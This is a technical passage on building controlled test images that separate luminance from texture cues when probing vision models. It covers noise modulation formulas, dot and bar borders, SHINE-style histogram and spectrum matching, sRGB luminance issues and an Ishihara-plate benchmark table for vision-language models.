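All of these designs need images in which the tester can change the brightness without changing the texture, or the reverse. This is difficult with photographs, because a picture of denim already combines a particular weave with a particular brightness. If the tester generates the image from a formula instead, separate parameters control texture and brightness. But generated patterns such as noise and dots don't look like cloth, so a model may treat them differently from the photographs in its training set.

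Most of the methods below come from research on human vision. In the usual task, a border divides the image into two regions, and the observer reports which way the border leans.

### Noise that changes in brightness or contrast

Random noise gives the tester the most control. Let I(x) be the pixel value at position x. An image whose brightness changes across the border follows the luminance-modulation formula:

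I(x) = I₀[1 + m·M(x) + c·N(x)]

An image whose contrast changes follows the contrast-modulation formula:

I(x) = I₀[1 + c(1 + m·M(x))N(x)]

The symbols have the same roles in both:

- I₀ is the average pixel value of the whole image.
- N(x) is the carrier, a fine noise pattern with a mean of zero. In the simplest case it is +1 or −1 at each position, with equal probability.
- c is the contrast of the carrier.
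- M(x) is the modulator, the coarse pattern that distinguishes the regions. For a vertical border it is −1 everywhere on the left and +1 everywhere on the right.
- m is the modulation depth, from 0 for no border to 1 for the strongest.

With I₀ = 0.5, c = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the luminance formula gives pixels of 0.35 and 0.55 on the left (mean 0.45) and 0.45 and 0.65 on the right (mean 0.55). With the same I₀, c = 0.4 and m = 0.5, the contrast formula gives the carrier a contrast of 0.2 on the left, where the pixels are 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.6 on the right, where they are 0.2 and 0.8. Both sides have a mean of 0.5, so a linear filter spanning the border doesn't detect it.

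The same value of m does not make the two borders equally strong, because m is a fraction of the mean in the luminance formula and a fraction of the carrier's contrast in the contrast formula. With I₀ at 0.5, m + c in the luminance formula and c(1 + m) in the contrast formula must also be at or below 1. Otherwise, some pixels would fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and clipping them can shift the means. Random draws seldom give exactly equal numbers of +1 and −1 on each side, so it is safer to set the numbers equal.

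The contrast formula equalises the means only on the scale where the tester applies it. If the values above are light intensities and the image file stores them with a typical exponent of 1/2.2, the mean pixel values are about 0.73 on the left and 0.69 on the right. To test a network, the tester should match the means of the pixel values the network receives.

Luminance modulation keeps the noise at the same absolute size on both sides, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the example. Relative to the local mean, though, the noise is stronger on the dark side, at 0.22 against 0.18. A real shadow works differently because it multiplies everything, including the texture:

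I(x) = I₀(1 + m·M(x))(1 + c·N(x)) = I₀[1 + m·M(x) + c(1 + m·M(x))N(x)]

The expanded version is the luminance formula with the carrier term from the contrast formula. A shadow therefore modulates luminance and contrast to the same depth, so the brighter side also has larger pixel variations. A tester should multiply to imitate a shadow, and add to change brightness without changing the size of the variations.

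Hutchinson, Ledgeway and Baker (2016) superimposed periodic luminance and contrast modulations and found that neurons' responses depended strongly on whether the peaks of the two coincided. They suggest that differences between neurons in this respect could help distinguish surface changes from shading and shadows.

The tester must also choose what the model reports. In their 2019 experiments on contrast borders, DiMattina and Baker randomised which side had the higher contrast and asked only which way the border leaned. If a luminance border is tested the same way, the observer can't succeed by checking whether one particular corner is bright. The sign of a filter's output no longer indicates the answer, so a model has to compare the size of the difference across one diagonal with the size across the other.

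The angle of the border affects which pixels are useful. The 2019 study showed that people used the whole of both regions when the border was at 45 degrees. When the border was only 6 or 7 degrees from vertical, they relied on the texture near it. Large tilts are therefore better for testing whether a model compares regions.

### Light and dark dots

Dots let the tester produce a difference in average brightness without a uniform step, which is the luminance texture boundary from the gravel example. Start with a grey background of 0.5 and scatter small flat dots over a quarter of each side. Light dots have a value of 0.9 and dark dots 0.1, so their amplitude, the distance from the background, is 0.4. On one side 70% of the dots are light and 30% are dark, and on the other side the proportions are reversed. The mean of each side is

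background + coverage × amplitude × (share of light dots − share of dark dots)

The mostly light side has a mean of 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.54, and the mostly dark side has a mean of 0.46.

The simplest luminance step with the same difference is a blank image with 0.54 on one side and 0.46 on the other, but a model might respond to it differently just because it has no dots. A closer match has equal numbers of light and dark dots on both sides, with 0.04 added to every pixel on one side and subtracted from every pixel on the other. The background, light-dot and dark-dot values are 0.54, 0.94 and 0.14 on the brighter side, and 0.46, 0.86 and 0.06 on the darker side. This step has the same means as the dot border and almost the same standard deviation within each side (0.200, compared with 0.196 for the dot border).

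In their 2021 experiments, DiMattina and Baker used soft-edged dots with a Gaussian profile, 8 pixels wide, in images of 256 by 256 pixels. The amplitude of such a dot is its peak, and its average over the 8 by 8 square is only about 36% of that. Soft dots in the worked example would therefore give side means of roughly 0.514 and 0.486, so switching from flat to soft dots requires measuring the means again.

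They expressed the border's strength as the proportion of unbalanced dots, which have no counterpart of the same polarity on the other side. In the worked example, 30 light and 30 dark dots out of every 100 have a counterpart, so 40 are unbalanced and the proportion is 0.4. With 32 dots on each side, the median observer of 17 needed a proportion of 0.31 to judge the border's direction correctly 75% of the time, and the best needed 0.16.

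This recipe fixes the overall mean, the number and size of the dots, and the contrast of the whole image. DiMattina and Baker also put equal numbers of light and dark dots on the two sides of the opposite diagonal, so that average brightness differed only across the intended border. Dot density has to be equal too, because people can separate textures by density even without any other cue (DiMattina, 2023, *Second-order boundaries segment more easily when they are density-defined rather than feature-defined*). The recipe does not control the shape of the brightness distribution, because one side has more very light pixels and the other more very dark ones.

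### Adding a shadow-like step

Experiments with dots alone did not show whether people were comparing average brightness. DiMattina and Baker tried dot amplitudes of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4. For the same proportion of unbalanced dots, the brightness difference is four times as large at 0.4 as at 0.1, yet accuracy depended on the proportion and hardly at all on the amplitude. A comparison of averages could still produce this result, because dividing the one-stage model's output by the overall contrast explains both it and the effect of adding matching dots. A network could do something similar, since vision transformers, for example, repeatedly normalise their activity. Running only these two experiments on a network would therefore not rule out simple averaging.

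The superimposed step was the more informative test. DiMattina and Baker's one-stage model measures the absolute difference in average luminance across each diagonal, L_R for a border leaning right and L_L for one leaning left, and combines them:

u = (g·L_R)^p − (g·L_L)^p

The probability of answering "right" is Φ(u), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals 0.5 when u is 0 and approaches 1 as u grows. The gain g and exponent p are fitted to each observer.

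If the dot border from the worked example leans right, L_R is 0.08, L_L is 0, and the model tends to answer correctly. Adding a uniform step of the same size that leans left raises L_L to 0.08 too. Then u is 0 for any g and p, and the model performs at chance. Dividing by contrast doesn't help, because it shrinks both terms equally.

DiMattina and Baker set the strengths of the dots and the step so that each observer would get about 75% right with either one alone. The observers did almost as well with the crossed step as without it, unlike the one-stage model.

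The dots might have hidden the step, since a step that people can just see on a blank disc could be invisible among dots and so have no effect on any observer. DiMattina and Baker therefore measured the step's visibility with dots present but uninformative. People still judged the original step correctly about 60 to 65% of the time. Three observers then repeated the experiment with a step about twice as strong, chosen so that they judged it correctly 75% of the time among the dots. It interfered significantly with the judgments of one observer, who was also an experimenter, but not with those of the other two.

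### Borders between natural textures

Photographed textures look more like a network's training images, but the tester no longer chooses the shape, size and spacing of the light and dark elements. For his 2022 experiments, DiMattina developed a way to make luminance texture boundaries from uniform natural textures.

The study also included a control that tests of networks should copy. Observers judged one luminance step while ignoring another, and the ignored step interfered much more than it did when they judged texture borders. Without this comparison, a small effect could mean that the distracting step was too faint to disturb anyone. The equivalent for a network is a task on which the same added step clearly lowers accuracy.

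Natural borders also differ in sharpness, which neither the noise nor the dot recipe varies. Shadows often have soft edges because the sun or a lamp is not a single point. The edge of an object is usually sharp. A model that appears to distinguish shadows from surface borders by texture might be using sharpness instead.

Both classifiers in the 2022 shadow-edge study by DiMattina and colleagues used luminance cues. Each started with 72 Gabor filters at three sizes. One passed the rectified filter outputs directly to a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The other, a filter-rectify-filter network, added a layer of 4, 6 or 10 units before the final answer. When tested on plain luminance steps after training, both were more likely to classify the edge as a shadow as it became blurrier or higher in contrast.

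The team then tested the role of texture by replacing every pixel on each side of a surface border with that side's mean. This removes the texture but keeps the difference between the means. For borders that the filter-rectify-filter network had classified correctly, the odds it assigned to "surface border" fell by a median factor of about 2 in one image set and 8 in the other.

But for borders the network had mistaken for shadows, the same edit made "surface border" more likely. The team's explanation is that filling each side with one value also creates a perfectly sharp edge, which makes both classifiers less likely to label the border a shadow. When the team blurred the new edge and restored its contrast, the median factors for correctly classified borders rose to about 6 and 48. The added sharpness had hidden much of the effect of removing texture, though the blurred version may overstate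 that effect because blur itself makes a shadow label more likely.

Their results also show why training and test images should come from different photographs. When both sets contained patches from the same photographs, the filter-rectify-filter network's accuracy approached 90%. On new photographs, the version with six hidden units reached 80% with one collection of surface borders and 74% with the other.

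The team couldn't vary blur, texture and luminance independently in photographs, so they proposed joining two textures artificially. DiMattina, Sterk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Local cues enable classification of image patches as surfaces, object boundaries, or illumination changes*. Their patches are 40 by 40 pixels, and three numbers between 0 and 1 control the sharpness of the border (σ) and the differences in texture (τ) and luminance (λ) across it.

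The construction uses an envelope E that is 1 on the left and −1 on the right. Between them it falls smoothly along half a cosine wave, over a strip 40(1 − σ) pixels wide. With σ = 1 the change is abrupt, and with σ = 0 it extends across the whole patch. The patch then takes three steps to build:

1. Compute the mixing weight Q = ½(1 + τE).
2. Mix the two textures: T = Q·T₁ + (1 − Q)·T₂. With τ = 1, each side ends up with a texture of its own. With τ = 0, both sides contain the same half-and-half mixture.
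3. Multiply T by the luminance envelope L = (1 + λE)/(1 + λ).

For example, with λ = 0.25, L is 1 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The Michelson contrast of this envelope always equals λ.

The study's 2025 preprint has λ in place of the first 1 in the luminance formula, which would make a patch with no luminance difference completely black. The form above fits the preprint's description of λ. The preprint also describes the textures as having a mean of zero, so the tester has to add a background level before the third step. Multiplying a zero-mean texture by L changes its contrast but leaves its mean at zero.

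The effects of the three numbers are not fully independent. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the average of L falls from 1 to 0.5, so patches with a stronger luminance difference are also darker. Using 1 + λE without the division keeps the average constant, as long as the brightest pixels stay in range. Mixing the textures also lowers contrast. If the two textures are uncorrelated and each has a contrast of 20%, an equal mixture has about 14%, so patches without a texture difference have less contrast than patches with a full one. The tester can correct this by rescaling each mixture. Texture and luminance also share one envelope, so they always change at the same place and with the same sharpness. To make them cross, as in the dot experiment, the tester needs a separate envelope for each.

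Sixty-seven students practised on 300 natural patches, divided equally among object borders, shadows and uniform surfaces, and saw the right answer after each one. They then classified five sets of artificial patches without feedback. At sharp borders, a larger luminance difference made them more likely to answer "object border" and less likely to answer "uniform surface". At blurred borders, it made them more likely to answer "shadow". The texture difference had little effect, except at sharp borders with no luminance difference.

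The pattern was the same in all five sets, which used different pairs of textures. It means that the effect of a luminance difference can reverse with sharpness. The task was to name the cause of an edge, so the results don't show that people fail to see texture differences. A tester who uses only sharp steps learns little about how a model responds to soft shadows. If sharpness varies with the class, the model has a third cue.

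### Setting a texture's statistics

The quilted patches control the border but not the difference between the textures. Grass and bark may differ in grain size, orientation and the balance of light and dark, and a correct answer doesn't show which of these the model used. Synthetic textures can remove this uncertainty by giving each statistic its own parameter.

The simplest textures consist of black and white squares, or checks. A two-by-two block of checks can have 16 patterns, but the statistics must be the same everywhere in the texture, which leaves ten independent parameters. One sets the proportion of white checks and therefore the mean brightness. Four describe how often the two checks in a pair match, for horizontal, vertical and two diagonal pairs. Another four concern groups of three checks, and the last concerns all four checks. A tester can hold the mean at 0.5 and make 70% of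 horizontal neighbours match, which produces short horizontal streaks.

Teşileanu, Conte and colleagues (2020) extended the method to black, grey and white in *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures*. Three levels give 81 patterns and 66 parameters. Two parameters set the proportions of the three levels, 16 describe pairs, and 48 describe groups of three or four. The two proportion parameters affect contrast as well as brightness. For example, a texture with 40% black, 20% grey and 40% white has the same mean as one with equal thirds, but higher contrast.

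To generate a texture, the team fills the first row or column at random and then adds the remaining checks one by one, using probabilities that produce the chosen statistics and leave everything else as random as possible. In their experiment, people saw an image for 120 milliseconds and had to find a strip of structured texture in random noise, or a strip of noise in structured texture. People were sensitive to the pair statistics, but they did so poorly on most of the statistics of three or four checks that the team could not measure a threshold reliably. Pair statistics are therefore the better choice for comparing a network with people, although a network may detect structure that people can't.

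Pair statistics are a poor fit for luminance tests because they also determine how much of a texture's variation lies at each spatial frequency. If neighbouring checks usually match, the texture has larger light and dark patches and more low-frequency energy, even though its mean hasn't changed. The tester can avoid this by varying higher-order statistics instead. For example, the tester could fill the first row and column of a black-and-white texture at random, then set each remaining check so that every 2×2 block contains an even number of white checks. On average, half of all checks are white and any two checks match half the time, as in random noise, so the texture and the noise have the same expected mean and spectrum. They differ only in the blocks, since about half the blocks in random noise contain an odd number of white checks.

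Natural-looking textures require far more statistics. *GramStatTexNet* (DuTell, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a texture by 28,929 numbers and creates new examples by adjusting the pixels of a noise image until its numbers match. Nine of these are the mean, variance and standard deviation of each of the three colour channels. Almost all the others are correlations between the outputs of filters with known sizes and orientations. These statistics separate pixel brightness from pattern more clearly than a deep network's features do, but not completely, because some filters keep the coarse light and dark areas. Deleting one family of statistics usually had little visible effect, which suggests the families overlap. The tester should therefore synthesise the texture first, then shift and scale its pixel values to the intended mean and contrast.

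### Noise with the same spectrum

Testers can make a matched control from a texture image by scrambling its phases. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. Scrambling randomises the phases but keeps every amplitude, so the energy at every spatial frequency stays the same. The mean, which is the amplitude at zero frequency, and the standard deviation also stay the same. Edges, lines and repeated elements disappear because they depend on waves lining up.

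Scrambling does not preserve the histogram, as a row of four pixels shows. The row 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 has one light pixel on a darker background and a mean of 0.6. Scrambling can turn it into 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, which has the same mean, standard deviation and amplitudes but has one dark pixel on a lighter background. A model that counts light spots could therefore tell the two rows apart. Scrambling can also produce values below 0 or above 1, and clipping these may alter the mean.

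For the fabric classifier, the tester would scramble each photograph of linen and denim. If accuracy stayed near 96%, the model would not need the arrangement of the threads, because scrambling destroys it. The model could be using brightness, contrast, or the spacing of the threads, which still affects the spectrum. If accuracy fell to chance, mean brightness would not be enough for the model to classify these images, because scrambling preserves each photograph's mean. The unfamiliar look of the noise might also have contributed to the fall.

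If an image contains a brightness border, scrambling the whole image spreads the border's low-frequency energy across it as cloudy patches. The tester can keep a border between two regions by scrambling each texture separately and then joining them.

Neuroscientists use pairs of this kind to study texture processing in the brain. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) tested how well networks' features predict the responses of 102 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 103 in the next area, V2. The neurons were recorded in monkeys that saw 450 images of textures and spectrally matched noise. Predicting these responses well doesn't by itself show that a network distinguishes texture from noise.

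### A factorial design

The tester can use these recipes to combine the cues in one experiment. A factorial design includes images with the luminance cue alone, the texture cue alone, both cues in agreement and both in opposition, with everything else unchanged.

DiMattina and Baker suggest a suitable texture cue, which is to replace the dots with oriented bars. Put equal numbers of light and dark bars on both sides, and make the bars vertical on one side of the border and horizontal on the other. The two sides then have the same mean, the same density and the same proportions of light and dark. For the luminance cue, add 0.04 to every pixel on one side of a border and subtract 0.04 on the other. The model has to report whether the border leans left or right. The four conditions are:

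- **Luminance only:** the step leans left or right, and both sides contain the same mixture of vertical and horizontal bars.
- **Texture only:** the orientation of the bars changes across the border, and there is no step.
- **Agreeing:** the step and the change in bar orientation lie along the same diagonal.
- **Opposed:** the step lies along one diagonal and the change in bar orientation along the other.

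In the opposed condition, the texture and luminance cues must point to different answers. Reversing which side is brighter isn't enough, because the border would still lean the same way and a model using either cue would answer correctly. Reversal would create a conflict in a different task, such as deciding which side is linen when linen is normally paler.

The table gives the expected percentage of correct answers for five idealised models when both cues are easy to detect. In the opposed condition, an answer counts as correct if it matches the texture.

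| Model | Luminance only | Texture only | Agreeing | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only luminance | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Uses only texture | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Uses both, follows luminance in a conflict | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Uses both, follows texture in a conflict | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Uses neither | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A model that uses only luminance and one that uses both cues but prefers luminance can score the same in the opposed condition, but they will differ in the texture-only condition. A real network's scores will usually fall between these rows. Suppose a network scores 96% with luminance only, 71% with texture only, 98% when the cues agree and 12% when they are opposed. It can use the texture to some extent, but follows the step in 88% of conflicts. Removing the step from the agreeing images reduces its accuracy from 98% to 71%, which leaves 21 of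 the 48 points above chance, or a corrected relative accuracy of 0.44.

The result in the opposed condition depends on the strength of each cue, so the tester should measure the cues separately before combining them. Schofield and Kingdom did this with people, presenting brightness, colour and texture patterns in separate images before making them compete within one. For a network, the tester can vary the size of the luminance step and the proportion of bars with the right orientation until each cue alone gives 75% accuracy. A model that doesn't use texture may never reach 75% with the bars, in which case the tester should use the strongest bar pattern and report the low accuracy. Repeating the opposed condition with steps of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 between the two sides would then show how faint a step has to be before it no longer determines the answer.

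A low score on texture-only images might also mean that the model can't handle these particular bars. If the score stays near 50% with contrast-modulated noise and with quilted natural textures, a general dependence on luminance becomes more likely.

The luminance-only condition can also show what kind of brightness difference the model uses. The tester runs it once with the uniform step and once with bars that have the same mix of orientations on both sides, with 70% of the bars light on one side and 30% on the other. If the bars are flat, cover a quarter of the image and have an amplitude of 0.4, the means are 0.54 and 0.46 in both versions. A model that averages each region would score about the same on both. A model that relies on a continuous edge would do well on the step and poorly on the bars, and one that counts light elements would probably do the opposite.

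## Matching or randomising luminance in photographs and colour images

A tester who uses real photographs of linen and denim instead of generated patterns has to edit them so that brightness doesn't predict the fabric. The tester could match brightness by shifting every photograph to the same mean, such as 0.5, or randomise it by shifting each photograph to a mean drawn at random from the same range for both fabrics, such as 0.4 to 0.6. Either way, a classifier that only averages pixels would get about half of the photographs right.

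Matching luminance is easier to interpret than randomising it, but matching too much can also remove differences in texture. Besides the mean, a tester can match the contrast, the histogram and the spatial frequencies, and each of these carries some texture information.

### Matching the mean and the contrast

Vision scientists often use the SHINE toolbox, a set of MATLAB functions that Willenbockel, Sadr and colleagues (2010), in *Controlling low-level image properties*, wrote for equalising images in experiments on people. Its simplest function sets the mean and standard deviation of an image's pixel values. If X is the image, m its mean and s its standard deviation, the new image E is

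Z = (X − m) / s

E = S·Z + M

M and S are the target mean and standard deviation. By default they are the averages over the whole set of images. To match only the mean, the tester sets S to each image's own s.

Suppose a row of linen pixels has luminances 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 (mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.1) and a row of denim with a stronger weave has 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 (mean 0.4, standard deviation 0.2). Matching only the means to 0.5 gives 0.4 and 0.6 for the linen and 0.3 and 0.7 for the denim. Also matching the standard deviations to 0.15 makes the rows identical, with values of 0.35 and 0.65, because it removes the stronger contrast that was part of the denim's texture. A tester who wants to remove only differences in average brightness should therefore match only the means.

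As with the noise borders, adding a constant to the pixel values changes the contrast relative to the mean, while multiplying them changes the size of the pixel variations, so no single edit of this kind preserves both.

If a picture shows an object on a plain background, matching mean luminance across the whole image can create a new cue. For example, if one image shows a pale object (0.8) and another shows a dark object (0.2), each covering a quarter of the image on a grey background (0.5), the image means are 0.575 and 0.425. Shifting both means to 0.5 changes the background to 0.425 behind the pale object and 0.575 behind the dark one, so a model could identify the object from one corner pixel. Willenbockel and colleagues give a similar example, and SHINE can adjust the object and background separately to avoid this problem.

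### Matching the histogram

As the phase-scrambled row showed, two images with the same mean and standard deviation can still differ in their histograms. SHINE can give every image exactly the same histogram in three steps:

1. Choose a target histogram h₀, h₁, …, h₂₅₅, where hᵢ is the number of pixels that should have the value i. The counts must add up to the number of pixels in the image.
2. Sort the image's pixels from darkest to lightest, putting pixels with equal values in random order.
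3. Give the first h₀ pixels the value 0, the next h₁ pixels the value 1, and so on.

The random order in step 2 adds noise wherever an image has large areas of one value. Willenbockel and colleagues demonstrate this with two uniform squares of slightly different sizes, one with the value 100 and the other 200. After matching, each square is a random mixture of pixels at 100 and 200. This is a serious problem for a texture test, because a blank surface now has a texture.

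Histogram matching causes a subtler problem in the gravel image, where three quarters of the pixels on the left are dark and three quarters of those on the right are light. Matching each side to a half-and-half histogram equalises the counts of light and dark pixels, but it also turns a random third of the dark pixels on the left light. This leaves light speckles in the dark stones on the left, and the same process leaves dark speckles in the pale stones on the right. The two sides still look different, partly because of the editing.

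SHINE has an optional procedure that repeatedly adjusts the image to make its structure more similar to the original's while keeping the histogram exact. This reduces the damage but takes longer. Photographs are also damaged less than flat patterns, because fewer of their pixels share a value.

If the histograms of two classes differ in the training images, a network can learn to rely on that difference. In *The SHINIER the Better*, Salvas-Hébert, Dupuis-Roy and colleagues (2026) present a Python version of SHINE that supports colour, and illustrate it with two convolutional networks trained to tell cats from dogs. They trained one network on cats with a histogram skewed one way and dogs with a histogram skewed the other way, and the other network on images that all had the average of the two histograms. They then tested both on images whose histograms no longer predicted the animal. The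 network trained on matched histograms was right 77% of the time, and the other 50%, which is chance. Skewed histograms can differ in mean as well as in shape, so the experiment doesn't show which difference the failing network had learned. It also didn't include a network trained on unedited photographs, which would have shown how much the matching itself reduced accuracy.

### Matching the spectrum

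Histogram matching ignores position, so one image may have its light pixels in a few broad areas and another may have them scattered. Spectrum matching deals with this difference. Unlike phase scrambling, it keeps each image's phases and replaces the amplitudes of its waves:

E = F⁻¹[A_target(f, θ) · e^(iφ(f, θ))]

Here f is spatial frequency, θ is orientation, φ is the phase in the original image, and A_target is the target amplitude, usually the average over the set. F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into an image.

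Images matched to an average spectrum often look cloudy, especially when they come from different categories. Averaging also mixes their textures. Regularly spaced threads produce a peak in the spectrum at one frequency and orientation, so matching denim and linen to their average adds energy at denim's thread spacing to the linen image, and at linen's thread spacing to the denim image.

SHINE's milder version only equalises the total amplitude at each spatial frequency:

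A_new(f, θ) = A(f, θ) · [Σ A_target(f, θ) / Σ A(f, θ)]

Both sums run over all orientations. If linen has twice the target amplitude at some frequency, the tester halves the amplitude of every wave at that frequency, so the proportions between orientations stay the same. The adjustment therefore preserves the direction of a weave but weakens differences in thread spacing.

Neither version removes the layout of light and dark areas, because the phases determine where those areas lie. A beach photograph with a pale top and a dark bottom will usually keep that arrangement.

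Replacing the amplitudes can push pixels outside the displayable range. SHINE then rescales all the images using the same values, because rescaling each image separately would undo the matching. Histogram matching and spectrum matching also partly undo each other, so Willenbockel and colleagues alternate them. In their examples, most of the improvement came within the first four rounds. Whichever property they matched last was nearly identical across the images, so a luminance test should match the histogram last.

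The damage was measured with an index of structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. For a face and a car, the index was 0.76 after one round and 0.74 after twenty when each round ended with the spectrum. When each round ended with the histogram, it was 0.80 after one and 0.78 after twenty. The index describes how similar the pictures look, so a texture classifier may lose more or less than these values suggest. The tester should measure the model's accuracy after each step to see which one causes a drop.

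### Matched controls in a model of visual cortex

Matching the mean can also leave a control image too plain for a fair comparison. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, a study of V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. They used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict activity in the V4 of three macaques from the images the animals saw. They wanted to know which of 3,048 sites, each covering a small patch of cortex, preferred solid-looking objects to flat shapes.

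They rendered three-dimensional objects with shading, then made flat shapes with the same outlines. A site might respond differently to the two just because one is brighter, so they included flat shapes whose uniform brightness equalled the mean of the shaded object. They scored each site with a solid–flat index:

SFI = (R_solid − R_flat) / max(R_solid, R_flat)

R_solid and R_flat are the strongest responses to the solid and the flat images. The index is positive if the site responds more strongly to solid shapes and negative if it responds more strongly to flat ones.

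But unlike a shaded object, a uniform shape has no internal contrast, so a difference in response could come from the lack of a pattern inside the outline rather than from depth. Bian and colleagues therefore added flat shapes filled with noise or random blobs, again with matched means.

One site shows why the plain control was not enough. Its average index in the shading test was −0.78, which suggests a strong preference for flat shapes. But its responses to all the images in that test were only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.30 to 0.42 for the natural images it preferred, which were rich in texture. Like shape bias, the index is a ratio, so a site that barely responds to either image can get an extreme score. Bian and colleagues conclude that uniform shapes alone might not establish a real preference for flatness at this site.

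They also compared solids and flat shapes that both carried photographic textures. The index changed sign at 787 sites, about 26%, when they switched from shading alone to texture, though many of these sites may already have had an index close to zero. All of these results are model predictions, so they need to be confirmed with recordings. A luminance test should therefore include one control that matches only the mean and another that also has some pattern at a similar contrast.

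### Which brightness to match

So far, "mean" has referred to the mean of the stored pixel values. The right quantity depends on whether the images are shown to people or models.

Most image files use the sRGB standard, which converts a stored value to light as follows. Let V be the stored value divided by 255. Except for very dark pixels, the emitted light, as a fraction of the maximum, is

L = ((V + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

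A fine checkerboard in which half the pixels are 0 and half are 255 has a mean pixel value of 127.5. It emits 50% of the maximum light, because half its pixels emit the maximum and half emit nothing. A uniform grey of 128 has almost the same mean pixel value but emits only 21.6% of the maximum (V = 0.502, L = 0.216). A uniform grey that emits 50% has a pixel value of about 188.

From far enough away, a person can't make out the squares, and the checkerboard looks about as bright as grey 188. A network that averages stored values gets 128 for the same checkerboard. If the tester uses grey 188 to match the two patterns for a person, their average stored values will differ by 60 levels, and a network can tell them apart by simple averaging.

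The discrepancy is smaller at lower contrast. A pattern that alternates between 25% and 75% of the maximum light has stored values of about 137 and 225. Their mean is 181, only 7 levels below the uniform grey that emits the same light. A network may still be able to use that difference, particularly if every textured region is off by 7 levels in the same direction.

SHINE's formulas for the mean, contrast and spectrum assume that the light from the screen is proportional to the pixel values. Willenbockel and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to correct for the monitor after matching. If the tester saves that correction into the files, the images fed to a network no longer have equal means.

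Colour adds another difficulty. The luminance of a pixel is a weighted sum of its red, green and blue light:

Y = 0.2126·R + 0.7152·G + 0.0722·B

R, G and B here are amounts of light, after the conversion above. A tester who needs equal luminance has to compute Y. Willenbockel and colleagues suggest converting colour images to a format with a separate lightness layer, such as HSL, and matching that layer, but HSL lightness is the average of the largest and smallest channels. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a lightness of 0.5, although yellow has a luminance of 0.93 and blue 0.07.

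A network's first-layer filters can weight the three colour channels in any way, so images with equal luminance (Y) can still produce different outputs. Reddish cloth with stored values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 and greenish cloth with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 have the same average over the channels, but a filter that uses mainly the red channel produces very different outputs for them. Matching each channel's mean separately prevents this, but it also removes the difference in average colour.

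| Purpose | What to match | How |
|---|---|---|
| Testing people | Luminance of the displayed image | Convert to light, match there, and check on the actual screen |
| Testing a network | Pixel values that enter the network | Match after all preprocessing, separately for each colour channel |
| Comparing people with a network | Both quantities | Use identical histograms, or a screen whose light is proportional to the stored values |

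Greyscale images with identical histograms suit the comparison because they contain the same pixel values in a different order, so they have the same mean stored value and emit the same amount of light. A screen with a linear response also works, because the light it emits is proportional to the stored values, but ordinary photographs look washed out on it. If neither option is practical, the tester can prepare one set of images matched in emitted light and another matched in stored values, and check whether both lead to the same conclusion.

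In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) built striped and noisy patterns in candelas per square metre, the standard unit of luminance, to compare 45 image encoders with people. They converted the patterns to sRGB for a simulated screen with a maximum of 400 candelas per square metre and fed the result to the encoders. They kept the values as decimals because rounding to 256 levels can create errors larger than the faintest contrast a person can see. The encoders therefore received the encoded version of what a person would view. However, each pattern had the same mean luminance as its uniform comparison field, so at high contrast their mean stored values would still differ.

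### Randomising brightness with luminance noise

The designers of early colour-vision tests faced a similar problem with people. In the 1870s they printed solid figures of one colour on a background of another. This failed because printing left visible edges around the figure, and because two colours that looked equally light to one colour-blind person did not necessarily look so to another (Regan, Reffin and Mollon, 1994, *Luminance Noise and the Rapid Determination of Discrimination Ellipses in Colour Deficiency*).

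The ophthalmologist Jakob Stilling solved both problems in 1877. He broke the figure and the background into small patches, so that edges appeared everywhere, and varied the lightness of the patches, so that the figure could not be identified by its lightness. Later tests of this type, including the Ishihara plates, use the same two methods. The figure is typically a number made of dots in one range of colours, surrounded by dots in another.

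Regan and colleagues built a computer version in which the figure was a C, and the observer had to say whether its gap was at the top, bottom, left or right. Each patch had one of six equally likely luminances between 7.6 and 17.0 candelas per square metre, and the figure and background had the same average luminance.

The figure and background must have the same average luminance, because noise alone doesn't hide a difference between means. Suppose the figure's dots average 0.55 and the background's 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. A single dot's luminance is weak evidence of which group it belongs to. But the average of 100 dots has a standard deviation of 0.02, so a filter large enough to cover 100 dots can easily detect the 0.1 difference.

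The results suggest that brightness did not reveal the C. Regan and colleagues tested 20 people with only two working types of colour receptor. Nineteen failed to find the C along at least one colour direction, even at the strongest colour difference the screen could produce. All 41 people with normal colour vision found it at much smaller differences along the two red–green directions.

Researchers also have to report the strength of the noise. Cormenzana Méndez, Martín and colleagues (2016) found in *Color Discrimination Is Affected by Modulation of Luminance Noise in Pseudoisochromatic Stimuli* that changing it alters how well people appear to distinguish colours.

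### Ishihara-style plates for vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in words. *ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on 500 generated plates, which showed the numbers from 0 to 99 in each of five colour sets sampled from real Ishihara plates. Each plate also had a clear version with only the dots of the number. The models had to name the number and, in separate trials, answer yes or no to a suggested number that was either right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

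| Model | Names the number, full plate | Names the number, clear version | Accepts the right number | Rejects a wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.8 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.4 | 96.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.8 | 12.4 | 0.8 | 99.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 80.8 | 67.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 9.8 | 95.8 | 6.0 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 7.6 | 97.2 | 54.8 | 54.0 |
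| Qwen2-VL 72B | 3.6 | 91.6 | 96.6 | 7.6 |
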